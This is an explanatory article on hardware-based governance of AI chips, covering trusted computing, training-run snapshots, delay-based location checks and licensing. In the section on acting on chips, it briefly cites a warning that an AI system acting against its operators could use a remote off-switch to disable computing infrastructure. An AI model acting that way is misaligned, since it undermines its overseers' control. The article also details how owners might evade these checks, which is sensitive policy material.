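# Hardware-enabled governance of AI chips and its origins in trusted computing

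## What is trusted computing, and why was it disputed?

Hardware-enabled governance of AI chips is a set of proposals, most of them published since 2023, for building security features into AI chips. These features would let a government, a treaty body or a manufacturer check how owners use the chips, or stop uses it has not authorised. An AI chip is a specialised data-centre processor for training and running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. A training run is the long computation that produces a model from data. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and the largest runs take well over 10²⁵ FLOP.

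Proposals for governing AI chips through hardware take most of their parts from trusted computing, a set of techniques in which hardware provides evidence about the software a machine is running. These techniques were standardised from 1999 on. In the early 2000s they set off a bitter argument over whether a computer should be able to enforce rules against its owner, and the AI-chip proposals reopen that argument.

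### The parts

Software cannot reliably check itself. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) pointed out that malware running with the same privileges as an antivirus program can switch the program off and hide. The remedy is a root of trust, a small piece of hardware that holds a secret key and on which all the device's other security checks depend. On a PC this is usually the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip designed to add no more than a dollar to the price of the machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia burns a unique key into fuses in the H100's silicon during manufacture, and that only one security processor on the chip can read it. Anyone who extracted such a key could impersonate the device.

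Firmware is the low-level software, stored in a device, that controls its hardware. Signed firmware runs only if it has the manufacturer's valid digital signature, a number that only the holder of the manufacturer's private key can compute but that anyone with the matching public key can check. On the H100, a small processor checks Nvidia's signature on the control firmware before starting it. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an owner could reinstall it to exploit the flaw. Designers usually prevent this with a counter that can only go up, for instance a row of fuses that the chip blows one by one. The chip rejects any firmware whose version number is below the counter.

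Measured boot keeps a record and blocks nothing. As the machine starts, each piece of code computes a hash of the next piece before handing over to it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if the input changes at all. The fingerprint goes into a special register, which software cannot set directly. Software can only extend it, by this rule:

new register = hash(old register, measurement)

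Suppose the register starts at zero, and the machine loads a bootloader and then an operating system kernel. The final value is hash(hash(0, bootloader's fingerprint), kernel's fingerprint). If malware has altered the bootloader, the first step gives a different value. The malware would then have to find a measurement that brings the register back to the expected value, which nobody knows how to do for a sound hash function. The hash is not strictly one-to-one, although Osborn and Challener treat it that way, because unlimited possible inputs share a limited number of outputs. Security therefore depends on the difficulty of finding a match, which can decrease as attacks improve. The early TPMs used a function called SHA-1, designed so that finding two inputs with the same hash would take 2⁸⁰ attempts, but by 2013 published attacks had cut the estimate to about 2⁶¹·⁵. The TPM 2.0 standard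 lets manufacturers change algorithms.

The TPM is also passive and records only what other code sends it. The chain of measurements is therefore only as trustworthy as the first piece of code in it, which the manufacturer has to protect from being rewritten.

A program can also "seal" a secret key so that the TPM releases it only when the register holds a chosen value. Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption works this way. If someone tampers with the bootloader, the TPM withholds the key and the disk stays locked.

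Remote attestation turns the record into something a distant party can check. It is a signed statement by a device of its identity and the software it is running. One exchange goes like this:

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the device.
2. The root of trust combines the nonce with the measurements in its registers and signs the result with a private key that never leaves the hardware.
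3. The device sends back the measurements, the signature and a certificate in which the maker states that the key belongs to a genuine device.
4. The verifier checks the signature, checks the maker's certificate, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the values it expects from approved software.

The nonce prevents the device's owner from recording a good answer, changing the software and then replaying that answer. More parties take part than the two who exchange messages. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's general description of the method, gives separate roles to whoever endorses the device, whoever supplies the expected values and whoever acts on the verdict. Whoever writes the list of expected values decides which software is acceptable.

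If all the checks pass, the verifier knows that a key certified by the maker signed these measurements after the nonce went out. This is useful, but it does not show that the machine is behaving well. Schoen (2003) stressed in *Trusted Computing* that the hash identifies the software but does not show whether it is good or compromised. An attacker who exploits a bug after start-up leaves the start-up measurements unchanged. The signature does not reveal what data the software is processing, or for whom, unless someone has written the software to report it, and it gives no information about other machines. The verifier also cannot rely on the measurements if the maker certified a key dishonestly or an attacker extracted one.

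The last part is the secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. *Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, describes how this works in Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). The processor hashes the enclave's contents as they load, then blocks even the operating system from accessing them. During attestation, a remote user and the enclave each send half of a key exchange, and the processor signs both halves together with the hash of the enclave's initial contents. The user then shares an encryption key with that exact program and can send it secrets through a machine that someone else owns.

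### From the PC to the AI chip

The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), an industry consortium, formed in 1999. According to *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003), Intel had first planned to put similar functions into its main processors, and gathered Microsoft and others into a consortium after a public outcry over the serial number in its Pentium III. The alliance published its first specification in 2000, and IBM was selling laptops with the TCPA chip by May 2002. Its successor, the Trusted Computing Group, took over the specifications in April 2003 and still maintains them. The latest version of the group's *TPM 2.0 Library* dates from March 2026.

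Microsoft announced a much larger plan in June 2002, called Palladium and later renamed the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base. It would run a small protected kernel beside Windows, with isolated memory, sealed storage, attestation and a secure path to the keyboard and screen. The privacy group EPIC warned of "an unprecedented level of control over users and their computers". Microsoft never shipped the full design.

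The ideas moved to the data centre instead. Intel added SGX to its processors in 2015, which reduced the amount of software a user had to trust. An attestation from the original TPM covered everything running on the computer, while one from SGX covers only the enclave. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, the industry's name for running work inside attested hardware. NVIDIA opened a private preview in July 2023 and general access later. The GPU and a protected virtual machine on the main processor form one enclave, and all data sent between them is encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on the newer Blackwell chips, encryption also covers the links between GPUs, and a GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation is verified.

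### The dispute over the owner's place

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued that the design would move ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. The leading case was digital rights management (DRM), which publishers use to limit what buyers can do with their copy of a song or film. In Anderson's example, Disney's server requests an attestation from a PC, confirms that the PC is running an approved player, and sends a film locked with a key that the chip will release only to that player. This uses the same cryptography as BitLocker, but to restrict the PC's owner rather than a thief.

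Anderson had bigger worries than music. A law firm that had received protected documents from a thousand clients would need permission from each of them before it could move its files to a rival word processor. A court could order a document deleted from every machine that held it. Owners could turn the feature off, but the chip would then withhold the keys to their files and bank accounts, so turning it off might become impractical. Anderson also suggested that a future American president might have one red button to launch missiles at China and another to turn off all the PCs there.

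In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, first published in 2002, Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called trusted computing "treacherous computing". He objected that the machine would contain keys kept secret from its owner. He also warned that programs would keep downloading new rules over the internet, and that some functions would stop if the owner blocked the downloads. This is similar to the expiring operating licences in some AI-chip proposals. Stallman did not object to cryptography itself. An encryption program like GPG lets users copy or forward a decrypted message freely, whereas a media player built on trusted computing would not let them do this with the files it decrypted.

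Seth Schoen, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a narrower argument, and I think it has held up better than the other critics' arguments.

Schoen accepted that isolated memory and sealed storage improved security, but he objected to attestation. Although a bank in 2003 could require customers to use Microsoft's browser, a customer could set another browser to identify itself as Microsoft's, and the bank could not tell. Attestation would give outsiders such as the bank a reliable way to check what software people ran, and therefore to dictate it.

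Schoen proposed a remedy called Owner Override. It would let an owner who was physically present and gave the owner's credentials have the machine sign an attestation describing any software the owner chose. A virus could not do this, so a bank or an employer could still detect changes made without the owner's knowledge, but the owner's own changes would stay private. Schoen acknowledged that, with Owner Override, people could no longer use trusted computing to stop cheating in online games, to rely on results from strangers' computers, or to control what happens to data sent to an adversary's machine.

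The defenders replied that the critics had conflated separate things. Safford, who worked at IBM Research but wrote in a personal capacity, answered an earlier edition of Anderson's FAQ in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002). Safford wrote that the TCPA chip executes nothing and so cannot block a program, and that the specification contained no list of approved hardware or revoked serial numbers. Safford described DRM as one possible application and compared blaming the chip for it to banning encryption because terrorists use it. Safford's strongest argument was that the chip was a poor tool for DRM because it was designed to protect users' data from outside attack and had no special defences against its owner.

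Microsoft (2003) made similar claims in its technical FAQ on Palladium's successor, saying that the design was not DRM, that owners would decide which programs ran, and that the design offered no defence against hardware attacks by someone in control of the machine. *A Trusted Open Platform*, which describes the same design, adds that any software could still boot and that users would have to opt in to the new services.

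The defenders were largely right about what the chip itself did, and Anderson's August 2003 edition describes it as a passive monitor. Their answer on economic pressure was weaker, because the right to decline an attestation is of little use if the bank, the employer and the film studio all insist on one. Microsoft also acknowledged that DRM systems could use its design, and that such systems aim to hold owners to policies they have accepted, even if the owners later try to get out of them.

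Later events have supported both sides. In a postscript, Stallman judged the TPMs of 2015 "not dangerous" because they had failed as a tool for DRM and served only innocent purposes, such as detecting secret changes to a system. He reversed that judgment in another postscript in 2022. TPM 2.0 does support remote attestation, and a Google service now checks whether a phone runs an official version of Android, so some banking apps will not work on GrapheneOS, a modified version. Schoen's example of the bank and the browser had come true on the phone. SGX also confirmed the fear of a gatekeeper. Costan and Devadas found that its original version required owners to get approval from a third party, then Intel, for every enclave they wanted to run.

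### Three uses of the same parts

Much of the dispute arose because the two camps had different users in mind. Safford was thinking of an owner protecting a machine from a thief or malware. A laptop owner wants BitLocker to work, and a company that attests its own laptops before letting them onto its network is checking its own property. Such owners would lose almost nothing with Owner Override.

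A cloud customer wants to keep data from the provider, but the provider owns the hardware. Nvidia's threat model for the H100 therefore assumes an attacker who controls the host's operating system, can tamper with traffic to the GPU and can try to replace its firmware. Providers invite customers to check the hardware because they are selling the assurance that the data is protected. Owner Override would defeat the check, since the provider, as owner, could sign a false attestation. The cloud industry has built a product on attestations that the owner can't falsify, a capability Schoen was willing to give up. The customer still has to trust the manufacturer, and Gu and colleagues found much of Nvidia's system undocumented and closed to inspection.

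When an outsider restricts a device's owner, the owner may never have wanted the check and may gain if it fails. DRM is the familiar example. Birkholz and colleagues list a more recent one, in which a manufacturer uses attestation to hide a machine-learning model from customers who bought the device it runs on. Most AI-chip proposals also involve an outsider restricting the owner, although a chip owner who wants to convince a rival that it is keeping a promise is somewhat like the cloud provider. The owner also has the hardware on its own premises and as much time as it likes to attack it. Safford called defence against such an owner "a much harder problem", and neither the TCPA chip nor Microsoft's design was meant to provide it. Nvidia's threat model for the H100 likewise excludes an attacker who opens the chip's package to probe the wiring inside, an attack that Gu and colleagues consider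 difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

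## How could an AI chip help prove what it was used for and where it is?

Remote attestation shows what software a chip is running at one moment. Enforcing a limit on AI training would require evidence of what the chip computed over weeks or months, and some assurance that its owner has no hidden chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a 2022 language model, proposes a way to provide both. Firmware on each chip keeps a sparse log of the models the chip trains, the owner keeps records that explain the log, and governments track each chip's owner from the factory onward.

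Shavit calls the chip owner the Prover and the party that checks the owner's claims the Verifier. They could be a company and its regulator, or two governments that have signed a treaty. The rule between them might cap the computation in a training run or ban certain training data.

The scheme assumes that the Prover is a "covert adversary", the cryptographers' term for a party that will cheat only if it can still appear honest. Shavit can therefore rely on detecting forbidden jobs rather than preventing chips from running them, but a government that didn't mind being caught could still run them. If a Prover refuses an inspection, the Verifier treats that as a sign of guilt, as a financial auditor would.

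### Random snapshots

A large model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, do not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a portion called a shard. Every training step changes the shard. Its contents at any moment depend on all the data and settings used up to that point, so it can serve as a fingerprint of the training run.

Shavit proposes firmware that occasionally freezes the chip, copies its shard of the model's weights to the Prover's storage and computes a hash of the shard. The firmware either keeps the hash in memory that no other software can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the Verifier trusts. The weights stay with the Prover. If the Verifier later asks about a hash, the Prover has to produce the matching shard and can't substitute another.

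The snapshots have to come at random times, because an owner who knew when one was due could load decoy weights just beforehand and restore the real ones afterwards. The firmware therefore takes a snapshot with some tiny probability at every clock cycle. In Shavit's example, each chip takes one every ten days on average. More frequent snapshots would slow training more, since the chips in a training run work in step and may all have to wait while one is frozen for a snapshot.

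Most of these mechanisms come from trusted computing. Signed firmware stops the owner from installing a version that doesn't log. Anti-rollback counters stop the owner from going back to versions that chipmakers have already signed but that don't log. Attestation shows that the owner installed the logging firmware in good time, rather than just before an inspection. Shavit also describes a more invasive variant, in which a trusted server checks and signs the owner's training code before the chip will run it. Shavit compares this to the way Apple's App Store controls which programs run on an iPhone.

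### Checking the transcript

The new part is the method for interpreting the log. The Verifier can learn almost nothing from a single shard, so the Prover must also keep a training transcript for each run. The transcript contains the settings and random seed, the training data in order, and periodic checkpoints of the whole model. The Verifier must then confirm that the training it describes would produce the shard in the snapshot.

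Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, and the result still wouldn't match exactly, because tiny differences between chips accumulate. Shavit adapts a shortcut called Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues published in 2021 as a way to prove who had trained a model. The Verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats only the training between them. Suppose the transcript gives a checkpoint W, and repeating the steps that lead up to it gives W′. The segment passes if

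‖W − W′‖ < ε

where the left side is the distance between the two sets of weights and ε is a small allowance for hardware noise.

Few companies would let a regulator, let alone a rival government, read their data and weights. Shavit therefore proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that is disconnected from the outside world. The Prover first gives the Verifier only hashes of the transcript, then later loads the real files into the cluster. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, reruns the chosen segments, tests whether the run followed the rule, and outputs a pass or a fail.

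This is the least settled part of the scheme. By 2023, other researchers had found ways to fool Proof-of-Learning, and Shavit's Prover is in a stronger position than the impostor that method guards against, because it knows the true transcript and might use more computation on a forgery than it used on the run. It could claim that a snapshot shows only the random starting weights, or report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would block both tricks by requiring every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed, so that the Verifier can reproduce them.

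The Prover could also commit to its data and settings in advance by having the chip log a hash of them. Nobody knows at that point which weights a future snapshot will capture, so the Prover can't prepare a false transcript that ends at them. It is not obvious how to extend this to reinforcement learning, where the model's behaviour generates the training data during the run. Shavit left a provably secure protocol as an open problem and suggested that Verifiers could meanwhile keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

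### How many chips to inspect

Ideally, chips would report their logs over the network, and attestation would guarantee the reports. Shavit concedes that this will not work against a well-resourced owner, because an attacker with unlimited physical access can undermine both attestation and the enforcement of signed firmware. Safford and Microsoft had set aside this "much harder problem" twenty years earlier.

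Shavit proposes inspecting a random sample of chips by hand. Most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide, especially if it has tamper-evident packaging. An inspector would check the serial number, read the log and look for signs of interference. The inspector could visit the data centre, or the owner could ship the chip to a neutral site. A chip from a forbidden run would show either the snapshot or the tampering, so finding one would be enough to expose the run.

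The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a·T·C)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] · (Tm / T)

where

- s is the number of chips the Verifier inspects per period
- p is the probability of catching a violation that the Verifier wants
- H is the size of the training run in FLOP
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day
- C is the number of chips the Prover owns
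- T is the length of the run in days
- Tm is the length of the monitoring period in days
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day.

For example, a Prover with 100,000 H100s might use some of them for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, with T and Tm both 30 days, f = 0.1 and p = 0.9. An H100 at full speed performs about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so the run occupies H/(aT), or about 3,860 chips, which is 3.9% of the stock. Each of these chips saves an average of three snapshots a month and has a 95% chance (1 − e⁻³) of saving at least one. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.7% chance of holding evidence. The Verifier would miss the run with probability 0.963 if it inspected one chip and 0.963ˢ if it inspected s chips, which falls below 10% at s = 62.

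Sixty-two chips a month is about 750 a year, close to the 771 that Shavit's table gives for a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Larger runs take far fewer inspections to catch. With the same 100,000 chips, a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 60 inspections a year, while one the size of GPT-3, at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, takes about 24,300.

If the rule forbids runs above H operations, the formula guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice that limit. A snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove a violation, because the Prover might have stopped there. To catch smaller violations, the Verifier has to set H lower and inspect more chips.

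Shavit also checked whether a Prover could avoid detection by changing the number of chips and the length of the run. Even using fewer chips for a hundred times as long lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because the Verifier gets more rounds of inspection. Using more chips for less time doesn't help at all, because the total number of snapshots stays the same and they are spread over more chips.

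For a worldwide system, Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the system would need about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 employed by the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

The burden on owners also looks tolerable. In the example above, the Verifier would pull about 0.75% of the chips. By comparison, an American supercomputing centre replaces about 0.45% of its AI chips each year because of faults, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

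Inspectors can be fooled, though. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men connected to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly sent real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. Shavit's inspection would be harder to fake, as long as the inspector switches the chip on, because a replica could not produce a signed log.

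### Work the scheme can't classify, and chips it can't see

AI chips also do other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish a training run from an unrelated job. The firmware may be unable to identify which region of memory holds the weights. Until someone solves this, the Verifier has to exempt some chips from logging, so the guarantee covers only the chips the Prover has agreed to have monitored. The Verifier can at best press for a larger share.

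The sampling also requires a complete list of chips to draw from. Shavit thought this was feasible for new chips, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips at the 14-nanometre scale or below. Monitors would count the chips leaving these factories, track them through packaging and sale, and record each chip's identity and owner in a directory. Whoever last held a missing chip would be responsible for it. Each inspection would also test the directory, since the owner would have to produce the exact chip the Verifier asked for.

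Chips already sold are a bigger gap. By 2023 hundreds of thousands had been sold, many without the necessary security features and some in places no government could trace. The untracked stock has grown since. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The run in the example needs fewer than 4,000 H100s for a month, so even 290,000 would be enough for dozens of such runs at once.

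Shavit's second defence against hidden chips was to look for the data centres that house them, but distributed training makes this less effective. Ordinary training needs very fast links between chips, so developers put the chips in one building, whose power use is hard to hide. In newer methods, known as DiLoCo, separate groups of chips each train a copy of the model for many steps and only occasionally combine their results over an ordinary internet connection.

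*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models a developer who spreads a training run of up to two years across sites linked at 100 megabits per second, each with no more computing power than 16 H100s. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 34 sites and about $31 million of hardware, roughly three times the cost of doing it in one place. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. These figures extrapolate far beyond the largest published run of this kind, which used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Small sites also limit the size of the model, so the resulting models would be worse than the FLOP totals suggest. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁵ FLOP run would only match a well-planned central run of about 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

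Distributed training changes little for chips in the directory. The Verifier samples chips rather than buildings, and an inefficient run needs more chip-time, which means more snapshots. But a developer can add older, untracked chips to a distributed run, and satellite images or electricity records will no longer reveal the sites. Verification then depends on the directory being complete, so Rahman recommends a chip registry with location checks, backed by whistleblower programmes and short-notice inspections.

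### Measuring distance by delay

A registry could use a location check, rather than an inspector's visit, to find out whether a chip has moved. Satellite positioning works poorly for this because the signals don't reliably reach inside data centres and an attacker can fake them with about $200 of equipment. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, IAPS, 2024) proposed measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message.

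A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce, as in remote attestation, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the time between sending and receiving sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away, or about 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre. The signature is essential because nobody can sign a nonce before it arrives, while *Secure Client and Server Geolocation over the Internet* (2018) notes that attackers can make ordinary internet pings look faster than they were.

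An owner can delay a chip's answer to make it seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. If the owner puts a relay beside the landmark and forwards the messages to a chip in another country, the extra journey adds to the measured time. The method is therefore good at proving that a chip is close to a landmark but poor at proving that it is anywhere else. For example, if the nearest restricted territory is 800 km from a landmark, a chip that answers within 5.3 milliseconds cannot be there, even if its signal travelled at the full speed of light. A chip that takes 20 milliseconds might be there, or might just have a bad connection.

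Slow connections are common because internet traffic rarely takes the direct route. According to IAPS, a round trip from Seoul takes about 356 milliseconds to Shanghai and about 349 milliseconds to Bratislava, which is some nine times as far away. Based on trials with real landmark data, IAPS expected that chips in their claimed locations would often fail a test based on the speed of light in a vacuum, perhaps more than half the time.

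Operators can reduce such failures by estimating distance from the typical delays measured between landmarks, but this gives up the physical guarantee. An owner with a private fibre line can answer faster than the typical delay, which makes the chip appear closer than it is. IAPS estimated that a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km away, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. If the system calculates the most likely position from several landmarks, the owner can also shift that position by delaying some answers more than others.

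An owner who extracted the chip's secret key could also put the key in a decoy near the landmark and move the real chip anywhere. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to identify chips by small manufacturing differences instead of a key. Their program makes a GPU's processing units compete to update a shared counter, and the order in which they update it varies from chip to chip. On 24 Nvidia H200 chips, the program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from one run and every time from the better of two runs.

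Timing is a weakness of this method because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. In 1% of that time, a signal at light speed could travel more than 4,000 km and back, so an owner who made the calculation 1% faster could hide having moved the chip across a continent. Tee and Happel acknowledge this risk. They have not yet shown that their fingerprints stay reliable when the temperature changes or the chip is transported.

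### Trials and assessments

Developers have demonstrated a basic version of delay-based verification on H100s. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, they used rented Google Cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that a working system would not need its own buildings. The demonstration shows that an H100 can take part in the exchange, but the published accounts give no figure for the error in the chip's estimated location.

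The accuracy figures come from research on ordinary internet-connected computers. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng et al., 2024) located machines to within 100 km across much of the area it covered, with a focus on the United States. According to an unsigned implementation plan with the same title as the IAPS study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, that work used 450 landmarks, and 80 landmarks gave similar accuracy in Europe. This accuracy is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but the result is less reliable near a border.

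Nvidia is building its own version, which estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. TechInformed, citing Reuters, said this version would come first to Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation than the H100 generation, and that Nvidia was looking at options for older hardware.

Two studies from September 2026 differ on how much this would achieve. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high and its cost as low. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which matches an earlier IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. In *Tracking AI Chips*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also prefers timed messages, with physical inspections to follow up leads, and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".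 But it warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET expects location checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, and wants a certified third party to run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

CSET's caution seems right, because chips often disappear between the exporter and the data centre, through shell companies in third countries, and a chip in a crate cannot respond to a landmark. A registry can flag a chip that never comes online, but the Verifier can't tell whether it is in a warehouse, behind a faulty firewall or running in a restricted country with its connection to the landmarks cut. The owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to let it respond unless the owner needs something in return, such as a renewed operating licence.

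A location check also can't show who is using a chip. A company in a restricted country can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and those chips will pass every location check because they are where their export papers list them.

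## How could an AI chip refuse work that has not been authorised?

Under some proposals, a chip would run only with permission. If smugglers cut such a chip off from the authorities, it would soon stop running. A location check, by contrast, works only if the chip responds, and the snapshots in Shavit's scheme expose a forbidden training run only after it has started.

### Why act on chips?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for governing AI through computing power, or "compute", based on four properties. Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable because a government can keep a chip from someone, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. It is quantifiable because regulators can count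 chips and the operations they perform. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a few companies dominating chip design, fabrication and the machines that print the circuits. AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, so governments could control them without affecting nearly all other computing.

These properties help a government decide who gets chips, but they don't show that a chip can limit what its owner does with it. Excludability normally ends when the chip is sold, and much of what Sastry and colleagues propose for enforcement aims to extend it past that point. Regulators could cap the speed of connections between chips so that owners can't combine them into large clusters. They could require each chip to hold a signed certificate that expires, and to stop or slow down without a valid one. They could also have cloud companies limit what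 each customer may use, which requires no change to the chip.

The most drastic option is multiparty control, in which a chip starts a large training run only if several parties have signed the job. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the permissive action links on nuclear weapons, which require more than one authorised person to unlock a weapon. Multiparty control would stop a reckless developer from acting alone, but it would give each signatory a veto over new technology. Signatories would have to know enough about the run to judge it, but the developer may want to keep those details secret.

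Designers could weaken the veto by requiring only some of the signatures. If any six of nine regulators can approve a run, four would have to withhold their signatures to block it. Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found no prototype of multiparty control and no settled answer to what happens when a signatory fails to respond.

Sastry and colleagues call enforcement through hardware "highly speculative", and they disagree among themselves about which measures would be desirable. They warn that attackers, or an AI system acting against its operators, could use a remote off-switch to disable computing infrastructure. Monitoring could expose private data and trade secrets, and central control over compute could help governments suppress dissent or help companies capture their regulators. They would therefore limit controls to industrial-scale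 AI computing and to harms too large to compensate for afterwards, review the rules at least once a year, and let courts review decisions.

### A licence from issue to expiry

A month earlier, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had published a more concrete design. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was valid and up to date and it had a current operating licence, if the rules required one. Whenever the manufacturer fixed a flaw in the firmware, the owner would have to install the fix or lose the use of the chip.

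Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes in detail a version of such a licence that existing chips might receive through a firmware update. The licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance, which in Petrie's example is 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for a chip like the H100, this allows just under seven days of use.

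1. The owner reads the chip's identity number and sends it to the regulator with an application. If the chip has no internet connection, an email from another computer is enough.
2. The regulator decides whether this owner may use this chip, signs the licence with its private key and sends it back.
3. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the signed firmware. It also checks that the identity number is its own and that the licence number is higher than any it has accepted before.
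4. The chip permanently records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
5. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence, and it does no more computing until it has one.

This is called offline licensing because the regulator needs no connection to the chip. The regulator can disable a stolen or smuggled chip by issuing no more licences for it.

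The chip must record used licences in memory that the owner can't rewrite, or the owner could reuse one licence indefinitely. Petrie suggests the one-way fuses that already prevent firmware rollback, but guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 spare fuses, used one per licence and worked for five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days. Switching the chip off also erases what remains of the current licence, so every restart would use up another. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it starts, for the regulator to sign. It would then need no record of used licences, but the owner would need the regulator's permission for every start.

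The scheme takes signed firmware, rollback counters and a unique device identity from trusted computing, and adds the meter, the regulator's key and the instruction to halt. The meter measures how long the chip is in use, not what work it does. Like a location check, the scheme therefore would not stop an owner from renting the chip to remote users, unless the regulator made the owner's next licence depend on who those users were.

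Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six months, but noted that chipmakers don't publish the details needed for an accurate estimate. Public documents suggested that the H100 already had the essential security features. CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop its hardened version, with most of the work going into tamper resistance.

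CNAS cites three products to show that the parts exist. Apple's iPhone blocks unauthorised apps, Google remotely checks that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised, and many online games use the Trusted Platform Module to stop cheating. Google's case is the weakest precedent, because Google is checking its own property and wants the check to work. The iPhone and the games restrict the owner, but a player who defeats a game's protection gains little, whereas someone who unlocked 10,000 smuggled AI chips would have a valuable data centre. CNAS says that commercial versions of these features need hardening before anyone relies on them against a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware.

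Chipmakers have little reason to pay for this work unless it helps them sell chips. CNAS therefore suggested that the US Commerce Department promise firms easier access to export markets, including lower-risk customers in China, if they build in specified security features.

### Slowing a chip down, or isolating it

A January 2024 working paper by Kulp and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation, is based on the same bargain. Its subtitle refers to technical solutions that would exempt chips from export controls. In October 2023 the Commerce Department had asked for ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train powerful models.

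As Ansari describes it, RAND's version of offline licensing cuts a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expires, so 10,000 smuggled chips would then do the work of 100. RAND compares the idea to Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features already present in a processor. RAND also notes that the H100 has counters for its floating-point operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips, so a licence could limit any of these as well as time. Ansari considers using these counters the cheapest route but the weakest against a determined owner, because Nvidia built them for debugging and owners can reach them through the firmware.

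RAND's other mechanism, the "fixed set", limits which chips can work together. Chips in an authorised group would communicate with each other at full speed, but their connections to any chip outside the group would be slow. This could be useful for export policy because a foreign hospital or university could buy a few powerful chips, while a buyer who collected thousands through shell companies could not easily join them into one large cluster. Attestation could identify the chips in a group, and the H100 already has fast links to connect them, but no chip yet enforces a bandwidth limit at the group's edge.

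Advances in distributed training have weakened this idea. One proposed limit is 1 gigabyte per second, which is 80 times the speed of the links in Rahman's model of training spread across many sites. If authorised groups were as large as the sites in that model, the fixed set would make a large run more expensive without preventing it. A lower limit might prevent it but would also interfere with ordinary scientific computing. Ansari found no published analysis of where to set the threshold.

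### Rules that can change

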